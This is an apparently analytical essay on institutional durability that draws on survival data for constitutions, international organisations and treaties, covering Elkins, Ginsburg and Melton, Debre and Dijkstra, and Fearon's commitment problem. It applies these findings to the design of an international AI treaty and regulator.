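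This literature describes several ways a rule's effect can change while its text stays in place. Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones until the additions matter more. In 1958, for example, Parliament began adding members appointed for life to a mostly hereditary House of Lords. Conversion means using an existing rule or body for a new purpose, often by reinterpreting ambiguous wording. Policy drift, a concept developed by the political scientist Jacob Hacker, occurs when changing circumstances alter the effect of an unchanged rule. Congress left the US federal minimum wage at $5.15 an hour from 1997 to 2007, while prices rose by more than a quarter.

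Layering, conversion and drift could all happen to an AI treaty. Its members could layer on exemptions for military systems or small companies, convert its inspection body into a tool for keeping out foreign competitors, or let the treaty drift by doing nothing as its compute threshold became obsolete. Increasing returns may encourage drift, since auditors who have spent years learning one test have a reason to defend it after it stops being useful.

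Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, write that until recently scholars of institutions generally treated them as fixed. Pierson's co-authorship suggests that these ideas supplement his theory more than they refute it. Drift is hard to demonstrate, though, because it consists of inaction that is difficult to see (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015, *Reassessing Policy Drift*).

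### What the theory predicts poorly

Arthur's model implies that nobody can reliably predict the winner before the early choices are made. The theory is also poor at predicting which laws will acquire defenders. Starr notes that Social Security lasted while many other New Deal policies soon disappeared. Patashnik and Zelizer, writing about Barack Obama's health insurance and financial reforms, argue that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile such commitments are. Set-up costs and loyal beneficiaries are easy to find behind any rule that survived, but finding them doesn't show that anyone could have predicted its survival.

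The end of an institution is also hard to predict. Starr says that a rule may look entrenched only because no determined opponent has tried to undo it. Decades without a serious challenge would then be weak evidence that the rule is strong.

If the theory is right, an institution's hazard rate should fall as it ages and people invest more in it. Researchers can test this prediction, but a falling death rate across a whole population would not be enough to confirm it, because the rate also falls when fragile institutions die first. In the earlier example of institutions with constant hazards of either 0.1% or 5%, the average hazard among the survivors falls to about 0.13% after a century, even though no institution has become safer.

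## Survival statistics: how long national constitutions last

National constitutions are a good place to look for a hazard rate that falls with age, because there have been hundreds of them and historians can usually date their beginnings and ends. Political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and law professor Tom Ginsburg published the standard study as a book in 2009, but most of the method is already in their working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007).

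### What counts as the end of a constitution

Elkins and colleagues listed the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. A document qualified if it was titled "constitution" or "basic law", contained provisions placing it above other laws, or created or suspended an executive or a legislature. Of the 792 constitutions they found, states had replaced 518 by 2006 and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

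The results depend heavily on the distinction between amending a constitution and replacing it. The study counts a constitution as surviving if politicians changed it through its own amendment procedure, and as replaced if they bypassed that procedure. By this test the US constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because its drafters ignored the procedure in the Articles. Replacement usually changes the content more than amendment does. Across 92 features of the texts, new constitutions have a correlation of 0.53 with their predecessors, whereas amended ones have a correlation of 0.98 with the previous version. But South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times by amendment, and Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

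### Nineteen years or nine

Summaries of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) disagree about its main result. According to Cambridge University Press's description, half of all constitutions last more than nine years, and Hirschl (2010) repeats that figure in *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law*. The University of Illinois's Cline Center has an almost identical description, but with "nineteen" instead of "nine". The book's conclusion gives nineteen years as the predicted life expectancy of constitutions since 1789.

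Nineteen years is the better figure. The disagreement probably comes from how constitutions still in force are counted. One adopted in 2000 was six years old when the data ended, and an average of ages to date treats it as if it had ended at six. An early draft by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) gave a mean of 14.9 years and a median of eight, and the publisher's nine may be an updated version of that median. Survival analysis instead counts a constitution still in force as having lasted at least as long as its current age. Using this method, the 2007 paper found that half of constitutions were gone by age 18 and 19% were still in force at 50. The same paper gives a mean of 17 years, but a survival curve through those two points implies a mean of at least 23, so the 17 is probably another average of ages to date.

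A median lifespan of 19 years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 3.6% a year, which would leave 2.6% of constitutions in force after a century. An even chance of lasting a thousand years requires a hazard of about 0.07% a year, roughly a fiftieth as high. The 2007 model covers 12,454 country-years, in which 571 constitutions ended, compared with the nine or so that would have ended at a hazard of 0.07%.

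The actual hazard varies with a constitution's age. In a blog post, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), Elkins reported that it peaks at 2.7% a year at age 15 and falls to about 2% by age 50. These rates are too low to produce a median lifespan of 19 years, so they must come from a different calculation. The 2007 paper found two peaks, around ages 10 and 35, and little sign that constitutions become safer before they are nearly 50.

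*Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) counts 37 constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1814, two of which, the American and the Norwegian, are still in force. If every constitution had a constant 3.6% risk of ending each year, the chance that at least one of the 37 would last 200 years would be about one in 40. Either the survivors became safer with age or they were safer from the start, and it is hard to tell which from the data.

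The averages also vary widely by place. In the 2007 paper they range from 10.2 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar, found an average of 43 years across the 95 constitutions he counted in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Democracy alone does not seem to explain such differences, since *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of democratic constitutions at only 16 years. Constitutions have not become more durable over time either. Those adopted after 1945 had a hazard 72% higher than those from before 1919, even after Elkins and colleagues adjusted for the other factors in their model.

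### Shocks and design

The theory behind the study builds on Weingast's account of citizens who resist a ruler together. It starts with a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows, perhaps because of a war or political crisis. The leader can respect the limits, change them by amendment or through a friendly court, or get rid of the constitution. A constitution should therefore last longer if many people would defend it and if it is easy to adapt.

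Elkins and colleagues tested this with a Weibull model, in which the hazard at age t is

h(t) = λp t^(p − 1) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The hazard falls with age if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. Each x is a circumstance or a feature of the constitution, and exp(β) is its hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 means that the feature doubles the hazard at every age. These are some of the ratios from the full model:

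| Factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Coup in the same year or the two before | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 1.12 |
| A court that can review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |
| Length of the text, from shortest to longest | 0.26 |
| Ease of amendment, from hardest to easiest | 0.05 |

In later work, the same researchers narrow the helpful design features to three: inclusion (public involvement in making the constitution), flexibility, and specificity (the amount of detail).

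The evidence is strongest for flexibility. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that is a standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk of ending is constant over time, these chances correspond to risks of about 0.7% and 4% a year. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a constitution would need a risk of about 0.07% a year, a tenth of the risk for the flexible constitution.

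The authors were surprised that more specific constitutions lasted longer, because they had expected long constitutions to be harder to adapt and so to end sooner. Ginsburg and Melton later suggested that detail gives clear guidance in a crisis and lets drafters make promises to powerful groups, who then want the constitution to last. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised to fit the result.

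The evidence for inclusion is the weakest. Approval by a referendum or an elected convention was associated with a higher hazard in dictatorships and a lower one in democracies, but the difference between these associations is only marginally significant. Constitutions written under foreign occupation did not clearly end sooner than others.

The effect of flexibility may be smaller than it looks. Part of it comes from the definitions, which count a constitution as surviving if a government rewrites all of it by amendment, but as ended if the government does the same by decree. When amendment is easier, more rewrites will therefore count as survival. The authors also measured flexibility indirectly, using the amendments that countries actually made to estimate how likely each procedure was to produce one. In the book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) make the more modest claim that design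 affects constitutional mortality almost as much as helmets affect deaths among motorcyclists, which fall by 39%. A 39% cut in constitutional mortality would raise the median lifespan from 19 years to 31, and the chance of lasting a century from 2.6% to 11%.

A bigger problem is that countries did not adopt these designs at random. Politicians who trust one another may be willing to make amendment easy, and the same trust may help the constitution last. Ginsburg and Melton themselves treat detail as a sign of political trust, because the parties had to agree on it. The model adjusts for wealth, ethnic divisions and democracy, but Hirschl complains that it handles these conditions less carefully than design. The hazard ratios are best read as showing which constitutions have lasted, and it is much less certain how much a country would gain by copying their clauses.

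### Norway and the United States

Norway's constitution of 1814 has all three features. An elected assembly of 112 men, 37 of them peasants, wrote it, and only three of the constitutions that states had adopted by then were longer. One parliament proposes an amendment, and a later one, chosen in a general election, must pass it by a two-thirds majority. Norwegians have made 316 amendments, in 67 different years. In 1851 they repealed a ban on Jews entering the kingdom, and by 1913 they had extended the vote from property owners and officials to all adults over 25. The constitution has stayed in force for two centuries, while many of its rules have been changed or repealed and a monarchy in which the king governed has become a parliamentary democracy.

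The US constitution is even older and doesn't have much of any of the features. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 although she smoked until she was 117 and ate about two pounds of chocolate a week. They think drafters who want a long-lived constitution should not copy the American one, just as people who want a long life should not copy Calment.

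Amending the US constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. But the Supreme Court has also adapted the text by reinterpreting it, so the constitution is more flexible in practice than its amendment procedure suggests. This reconciles its long life with the claim that flexibility helps constitutions last, but makes the claim harder to test. If courts can supply flexibility wherever the procedure lacks it, few long-lived constitutions could count as evidence against the claim.

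### Amendment rules and amendment habits

The difficulty of amending a constitution is hard to measure. Donald Lutz made an influential attempt in "Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment" (1994), which covers the American states and about thirty countries. He scored each step in an amendment procedure and added up the scores. Constitutions with more difficult procedures had fewer amendments, longer texts had more, and constitutions amended at a moderate rate tended to last longest. Very frequent amendment may be a sign that a constitution suits its country or state poorly, and when amendment is very rare, replacement may be the only way to change it.

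Ginsburg and Melton challenged this approach in "Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?" (2015). Researchers' indexes of amendment difficulty differ on which constitutions are rigid, and a two-thirds vote is much harder to win where two parties are evenly matched than where one dominates. Ginsburg and Melton proposed that countries have an "amendment culture", a shared attitude about how normal it is to amend the constitution. Their proxy for it, how often a country had amended its previous constitution, predicted amendments better than the formal rules did.

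If they are right, a country that copied Norway's amendment procedure might not use it as often as Norway does. An AI charter would have no predecessor and so no culture of amendment. Its members could try to create one by scheduling small, uncontroversial amendments in the first few years, before they need a large one.

### Clauses that nobody may change

Norway's drafters also banned any amendment that would alter the "spirit" of the constitution. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has a more precise ban. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the country's division into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

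Courts have to decide what such clauses cover, and their rulings have varied. Germany's Constitutional Court has been cautious. In 1970 it upheld, over the dissent of three judges, an amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned or letting them go to court. In 2009 it approved the European Union's Lisbon Treaty but held that Article 79(3) limits how much power Germany can transfer to the EU. India's constitution has no comparable clause, but its Supreme Court ruled in 1973, by seven votes to six, that parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure", and it has since struck down amendments on that ground. Honduras's constitution banned presidential re-election and any amendment of that ban. The Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term in 2017.

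An unamendable clause gives the final decision to whoever controls the court. It also does not stop a government from discarding the whole constitution. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment for ten years, but Bolivia adopted a new one in 1831. Such clauses protect whatever their writers choose, which in Fiji's 2013 constitution includes grants of immunity.

Term limits in Latin America illustrate the choice that drafters face. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia instead got their limits relaxed by amendment. Mexico has kept its one-term limit since 1917. In Elkins and colleagues' data, the three amended constitutions count as surviving, but only Mexico's limit kept restraining presidents.

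A constitution can also survive without much effect on behaviour. Mexico's did not match how politicians governed until the 1940s, and it did not bring competitive elections until the 1990s. Replacing constitutions can have little effect too. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 while its government stayed authoritarian.

### Should constitutions expire?

Thomas Jefferson thought that constitutions should not last long. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from European mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about nineteen years later, and he concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that period. He argued that the power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions and special interests would block repeal. In an 1816 letter he still mocked people who regarded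 constitutions with "sanctimonious reverence".

Madison replied in February 1790 that a government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might be left for a time with no government at all. Property and other legal rights would become uncertain as each expiry date approached, encouraging violent struggles over what came next. He added that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens from the dead, and that people who leave a law in place can be taken to consent to it.

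Elkins and colleagues note that Jefferson's nineteen years match the life expectancy they estimate for constitutions. This does little to settle the argument between Jefferson and Madison, because Jefferson wanted orderly renewal on a known date, whereas about half of all new constitutions have come into force within three years of a regime change. Elkins and colleagues lean towards Madison, observing that stable democracies tend to have long-lived constitutions, with France as a rare exception. But they accept that stability could be the reason those constitutions last.

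The members of an AI charter could compromise by fully reviewing it every nineteen years and keeping the old text in force until they agree on a new one. That would avoid the gap in authority that Madison warned about, but a determined minority could preserve outdated rules indefinitely. Jefferson had the same complaint about relying on repeal.

### Which clauses of an AI charter to entrench

In the 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues argue that the right amount of flexibility depends partly on how fast technology changes. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. A training-compute threshold would probably become outdated much sooner than those articles did.

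This favours making the technical clauses easy to change. A technical committee could revise the compute threshold, the required tests and the reporting rules every year by simple majority. The members could entrench a few other clauses, such as the duty to get outside approval before training a dangerous model, the inspectors' independence and budget, and the amendment procedure itself. If a simple majority could change the procedure, it could then change any clause the procedure was meant to protect.

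The weak point is that changing an easily amended clause can cancel an entrenched one. A committee that raised the compute threshold a thousandfold would in effect repeal the duty to get approval, even though the entrenched clause was unchanged. One remedy is to let a simple majority lower the threshold but require two-thirds to raise it. Norway requires an election between the proposal and adoption of a constitutional amendment. A similar rule could protect the entrenched clauses against a government in a temporary panic, but it would be far too slow for the threshold.

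Even the entrenched clauses should probably have some lawful route to amendment. Without one, a government that finds them intolerable must either obey or leave, and the record of constitutions suggests that many would leave. The case for allowing amendment is stronger for a national charter than for a treaty body, because flexibility does not appear to help international organisations survive.

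## Survival statistics: international organisations, treaties and agencies

An international AI regulator would probably be an intergovernmental organisation, a body that states create by agreement, with its own headquarters, staff and budget. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 such organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, and found that 218 (39%) had ended by 2015. Scholars had long assumed that such organisations rarely end.

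Successor organisations replaced 61 of the 218 organisations that ended, and another 40 merged with existing bodies. Members formally dissolved 58, 48 ended through inactivity, and four ended because their founding treaties expired. Excluding successions and mergers, after which some of the work usually continued elsewhere, the share of organisations that ended is about 20%.

The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but this figure excludes the survivors. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) used survival analysis on a sample of 150 organisations and found a median lifespan of about 65 years, compared with 19 for constitutions. A constant hazard of 1.1% a year would produce that median and give an organisation a 34% chance of lasting a century.

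The actual hazard has varied widely between decades. In the 1980s, 5% of existing organisations ended (about 0.5% a year), compared with 29% in the 1940s (about 3.4% a year). If every decade were like the 1980s, 59% of organisations would last a century, compared with only 3% if every decade were like the 1940s. Peace between the great powers does not guarantee survival, since 18% of organisations ended in the 1990s.

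Eilstrup-Sangiovanni looked separately at the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began. She attributes 16 deaths to the war, including some in the decade after it. Nine of the 12 European organisations died, but only four of the 25 global ones. Two of the 19 technical organisations died, as did both security organisations. The survivors had an average of 14 members, compared with seven for those that died. Fourteen of the original 47 were still operating in 2015, which implies a hazard of about 1.2% a year over a century that included two world wars.

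Across the whole dataset, organisations are most likely to die in their first three decades, and the risk levels off at around age 50. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, but so would the early death of the weakest organisations. Evidence from the First World War does not support the idea that age itself protects organisations, because those that survived the war and those that did not were almost equally old in 1914.

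### Which organisations last

Survival differs most clearly by the kind of work an organisation does. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, technical and scientific organisations had about 60% of the risk of ending at any given time that economic ones had. Security organisations had about 1.8 times the risk of economic ones, but only if an organisation with a successor counts as surviving. She suggests that a war or a shift in power can remove a security organisation's whole purpose, whereas states still need technical work done and tend to pass it to a new body.

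Her finding that open, global organisations last longer is less secure. In the raw data, 28% of global organisations ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. In her regression, European organisations also have about seven times the hazard of global ones, but limiting membership to a region lowers the hazard by more than being European raises it. Most global organisations are open to all states and regional ones are not, so the two effects are hard to separate.

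The number of members is a more consistent predictor: ten extra members are associated with a 27% lower hazard. But she counted members at the end of each organisation's life, so an organisation could look small because its members were already leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, reran her model on 485 organisations, using the previous year's membership. Larger organisations still had a lower hazard, as did technical and general-purpose ones.

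### Alive on paper

None of these studies measures whether an organisation affects anyone's behaviour. The political scientist Julia Gray, whose 2018 study Eilstrup-Sangiovanni discusses, divides organisations into the living, the dead and "zombies", which continue in name but do very little. Zombies can become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and resumed activities in 2012.

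Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead after ten years without activity, so one that met every nine years and achieved nothing would still count as alive. Her 39% is therefore probably lower than the share of organisations that have stopped having any effect. Gray found that the vitality of international trade organisations depended on the quality of their staff and on how freely the staff could act.

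### Staff and flexibility

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether the design of an organisation predicts its survival. Of their 150 organisations, 36 had died by 2014, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had joined another. They sampled at random within each region and policy field, then added prominent organisations such as the UN and NATO if the draw had missed them.

The size of an organisation's secretariat, its permanent staff, was the only clear predictor of whether it died. In the main model for 1945–2014, the risk of dying at any given time was about a tenth as high for organisations with more than 50 staff as for smaller ones. Wars between members, falling national incomes and the spread of power among members had no significant effect. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

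Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff might keep an organisation alive by brokering compromises, finding new tasks and looking for other sources of money. When the United States stopped funding the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other states to contribute more.

A weakness in the staff figures favours this result. Exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed these as small where other literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small only because they left few records.

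Flexibility, by contrast, did not significantly predict survival, either as a combined score or through most of its separate features. Debre and Dijkstra recorded whether each founding treaty allowed withdrawal, allowed amendment or set an end date, left the mandate vague, and let members decide by majority. Majority voting was a partial exception, associated with a higher risk of death in roughly the first ten years and a lower risk afterwards.

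### Why flexibility seems to help constitutions

Ease of amendment was one of the strongest predictors of how long constitutions lasted. The results differ partly because Elkins and colleagues estimated how easily politicians could amend each constitution in practice, whereas Debre and Dijkstra recorded whether a clause existed. Many treaties copy the same template, and only about a quarter lack an amendment or withdrawal clause. Debre and Dijkstra's measure also gives the same score to an amendment clause that requires every member's consent and one that requires a simple majority.

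The sample of organisations is also too small to rule out a large effect, with at most 36 endings compared with 571 in the constitutional model. Debre and Dijkstra's combined flexibility score has a hazard ratio of 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.4, so flexibility could cut the hazard by more than half or triple it.

Constitutions and organisations may also die for different reasons. A country with an unworkable constitution still needs one, so if it cannot amend the old text, it has to write a new one. States that no longer want an organisation can stop attending, and no amendment procedure would prevent that. If this explanation is right, flexibility should protect organisations against replacement more than against death. Debre and Dijkstra found no effect on replacement either, but 16 replacements are too few for a useful test.

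The differences in measurement and sample size are enough to explain the conflicting findings. A written amendment clause probably does little to help an organisation survive. Nobody has shown whether a procedure that members can actually use would help more.

### Do staff keep organisations alive?

As with constitutional design, cause and effect are hard to separate here, because states may give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem, known as endogeneity, but do not resolve it.

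Endogeneity alone could produce a large difference in survival between well-staffed organisations and others. Suppose states value half of all organisations, which have a hazard of 0.3% a year, and care little about the other half, which have a hazard of 3%. They give a large staff to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but staff size has no effect on survival. The average hazard is then 0.84% among the well-staffed organisations and 2.46% among the others. A researcher who could not observe how much states valued each organisation would conclude that a large staff cuts the hazard by two-thirds.

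Cases like the refugee agency suggest that staff help organisations survive, but these cases include only organisations that survived. Organisations that gained or lost staff for reasons unrelated to their members' commitment would provide better evidence.

### When members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied withdrawals from 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014. In general, a withdrawal did not significantly raise the risk that the organisation would die, even when several states left together. Only 7% of the organisations that died had seen a member withdraw in an earlier year. In about 40% of cases, the withdrawing state later rejoined.

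The departure of a founding member was more dangerous, with about five times the usual hazard in the following year. This may be partly because members leave organisations that are already in decline. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 by not signing its new treaty, and the council ended in 1990, but new technology and competition from non-members had been pushing down the price of tin.

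Withdrawals by economically powerful members, by contrast, seemed to lower an organisation's risk of dying. The estimated hazard after such a withdrawal is practically zero, which probably means that no organisation in the data died within a year of the announcement. Five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member eventually died. "Powerful" is a broad category here because it includes the three largest economies in any organisation, however small.

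Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a powerful state's exit can prompt reforms or unite the remaining members. When the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that organisations fare better when the departed state returns, but this is weaker evidence because a state can rejoin only an organisation that still exists.

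They report that the United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six, and that none of the 12 ceased to exist. The count apparently omits the Tin Council.

Donald Trump's second presidency is a much larger test. In January 2025 he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he issued a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them UN bodies.

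Past withdrawals are an uncertain guide to the current US withdrawals. The United States helped found many of the organisations and is their richest member, so the two findings about important members lead to opposite predictions. Its earlier exits were also spread over 92 years. Other governments may be able to replace American money in one organisation but not in dozens at once.

Many of the 31 UN bodies were also created by the UN itself rather than by a treaty between states, and the survival studies leave out bodies of this kind. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that such bodies died at a significantly higher rate than treaty-based organisations between 1981 and 1992. An AI body created by a UN resolution would belong to this more fragile group.

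Deaths will be a slow measure of the damage. If one of these organisations stopped meeting in 2026 but nobody dissolved it, it would still count as alive under the ten-year rule until 2036. Changes in budgets, staff and completed work should show the effects sooner.

### National commitments

Changes of government threaten domestic agencies too. Debre and Dijkstra cite a 2002 study by David Lewis, *The politics of agency termination*, which found that an agency is more likely to be terminated when its opponents gain power. A national AI regulator that only one party supports would face the same risk.

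The form of an international agreement may indicate how broad its domestic support is. A US president can submit an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority, or conclude it as an executive agreement, which needs at most a simple majority in both houses of Congress. International law treats the two alike. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements stayed in force, using 7,966 agreements that the State Department listed between 1982 and 2012, of which only 5% were treaties.

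Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after adjusting for subject, partner country, president and the president's support in the Senate. Over the roughly thirty-year period, a typical agreement had a 14% chance of ending if it was a treaty and a 40% chance if it was an executive agreement. The corresponding hazards are about 0.5% and 1.7% a year.

Nyarko attributes the gap to the political effort of winning a two-thirds Senate vote, which presidents make mainly for promises they take seriously. If so, the gap should widen when a president has less support in the Senate. It did, but only slightly, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. His explanation also implies that much of the gap comes from which agreements presidents choose to submit. Making a weakly supported AI agreement a treaty might therefore do little to prolong it, although the Senate vote would at least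 test its support.

### Designing an international AI body

The findings on staff support giving an AI body a substantial permanent secretariat from the start, with income that no single member can cut off. The European Commission of the Danube, which regulated shipping on the lower river from 1856 to 1939, collected dues from ships, could borrow on private markets and issued binding rules without its members' direct approval. It survived the First World War, although its membership changed to suit the victors. An AI body could charge developers for inspections, but it would then depend for income on the companies it inspected.

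Treaty ratification is worth seeking in the United States, mainly because it shows whether support extends beyond the president's party. It does not prevent a later president from leaving. For example, the January 2026 withdrawal memorandum covers the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992.

A large membership seems to help an organisation survive, but in Barrett's models, large treaties tend to be stable when there is little to gain from cooperating. One solution is to create two institutions. A technical organisation open to every state could define tests, measure computing power and train inspectors. The few states able to build the most dangerous models could agree on limits among themselves. If the limits collapsed, the technical organisation might survive and make a new agreement easier to reach.

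The evidence on whether broad mandates help organisations survive is mixed. General-purpose organisations do well, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's separate measure of scope shows no clear advantage for broad ones. In Debre and Dijkstra's data, organisations with vague mandates had about a third of the hazard of those with precise ones, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance. A vague mandate lets an organisation find new work when its original task disappears. An AI body could therefore survive by giving up the task that mattered, so its core duty should be precise even if its other functions are not.

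Technical work protects an organisation only while states regard it as technical. The International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874) survived both world wars. A conference on the technical unification of Europe's railways, founded in 1882, had a similar task, but because armies moved by rail, France and Germany struggled for control of it. The struggle left it practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. An organisation that sets standards for AI could face the same struggle if armed forces come to depend on the models it tests.

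## Historical cases: power shifts and the collapse of international orders

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What kills international organisations?* (2021) found that international organisations die most often when power shifts quickly between states. This pattern does not explain why states abandon an agreement instead of revising it to suit the new balance of power. A theory that political scientists developed to explain wars offers one answer.

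### A promise that the stronger side will break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a peaceful bargain would spare both the destruction. One of his answers is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer some bargain to war but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and war destroys 10% of whatever remains. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 now but only 0.3 in the second period. Fighting now gives it 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 on average. To avoid war, the rising state can give up the whole first-period prize, worth 1. But in the second period it could get 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. It can therefore credibly offer at most 0.37 for that period. The declining state would get at most 1.37 from peace,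 which is less than the 1.44 it expects from war, so it fights.

Both states would prefer a bargain that gave the declining state 1.5 and the rising state 0.5 to war, which leaves the rising state with only 0.36. But the rising state would break that bargain in the second period. If the declining state's later chance of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rising state can credibly offer up to 1.55, and peace holds. Peace requires that later chance to be at least about 0.38.

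The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In a three-period version where the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.55 and then to 0.3, war at the start is worth 2.16 to that state. The rising state can credibly offer it 2.19, so peace holds. If the chance instead drops to 0.3 in a single step and stays there, the rising state can credibly offer only 1.74, and the declining state does better by fighting at the start.

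Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. Let d be the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If the game has no end and both sides are very patient, war breaks out when the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall in one period by more than

d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, a fall of more than 11 percentage points in one side's power is enough to break an agreement. If war would destroy 30%, it takes a fall of 43 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. Very destructive weapons therefore protect agreements from shifts in power, unless some new technology lets one side win with little destruction.

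Fearon stresses that a declining state may fight even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. Better inspections would not remove the problem, since it can arise even when both sides agree completely about who is gaining and how fast. For an AI treaty, "fighting" could mean sabotage, or leaving the treaty to race while there is still a chance of winning.

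### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia settled Europe's borders at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 and agreed to keep meeting. They admitted France to this arrangement, the Concert of Europe, in 1818. The written terms for the balance of power were in the territorial settlement, and the Concert had no voting shares or quotas.

Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, argues that the settlement was self-enforcing because its benefits roughly matched each state's military strength. This gave the states able to overturn it no reason to try, and gave those able to stop them good reason to do so. On this account, the powers could behave more peacefully than they had in the eighteenth century without changing their goals.

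The powers could also adjust the terms at conferences. Müller notes in *The Concert of Europe* that unrest in small countries tended to draw the large ones into clashes. When Belgium rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830, the five powers met in London and eventually agreed on an independent, neutral Belgium. They had less success with changes that shifted power among themselves. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War from 1854, and the unification of Italy and Germany involved three more wars between great powers by 1871. Germany then became the strongest state on the continent.

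The Concert of Europe lasted 39 years if it ended with the Crimean War, or 99 if it ended with the First World War, the end point given by EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. Historians also disagree about whether it affected anyone's behaviour. A RAND paper by Lascurettes describes sceptics who consider it mostly high-minded rhetoric. Jennifer Mitzen argues in *Power in Concert* that meeting in a public forum made states feel less free to depart from positions they had taken there, though she accepts that this did not always work.

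Even if the Concert worked, it may be hard to copy. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's view that concerts arise only after a major war to contain a potential hegemon. If Jervis is right, states would be unlikely to form one for AI before such a war.

### Battleship ratios and the League of Nations

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a much more exact balance. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. The treaty also required a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. A country could leave on two years' notice, but the treaty could not end before 1936.

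The parties adjusted the terms at London in 1930, extending the limits to smaller warships, with a ratio of 10:7 between the United States and Japan in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Japanese nationalists still regarded the agreement as a humiliation. When Japan demanded equality in all classes, Britain and the United States refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

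Japan's politics had changed more than its relative strength when it withdrew from the naval limits. American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's by far more than five to three, so the ratio was arguably generous to Japan, and some of its own admirals had defended it on that ground. Once the limits were gone, a huge American building programme in 1940 made Japan the declining side, and it attacked in December 1941, before most of the new ships were ready. Fearon's model fits the decision to attack better than it fits the withdrawal.

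The League of Nations, founded in 1920, adjusted the seats on its Council more readily than it adjusted borders. The Council began with permanent seats for Britain, France, Italy and Japan, and added Germany in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934. The League's Covenant also let its Assembly advise members to reconsider outdated treaties, but this never led to a revision. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1933, after the Assembly condemned its occupation of Manchuria. Germany left the same year and Italy in 1937. The League had little influence by the time its members dissolved it in 1946.

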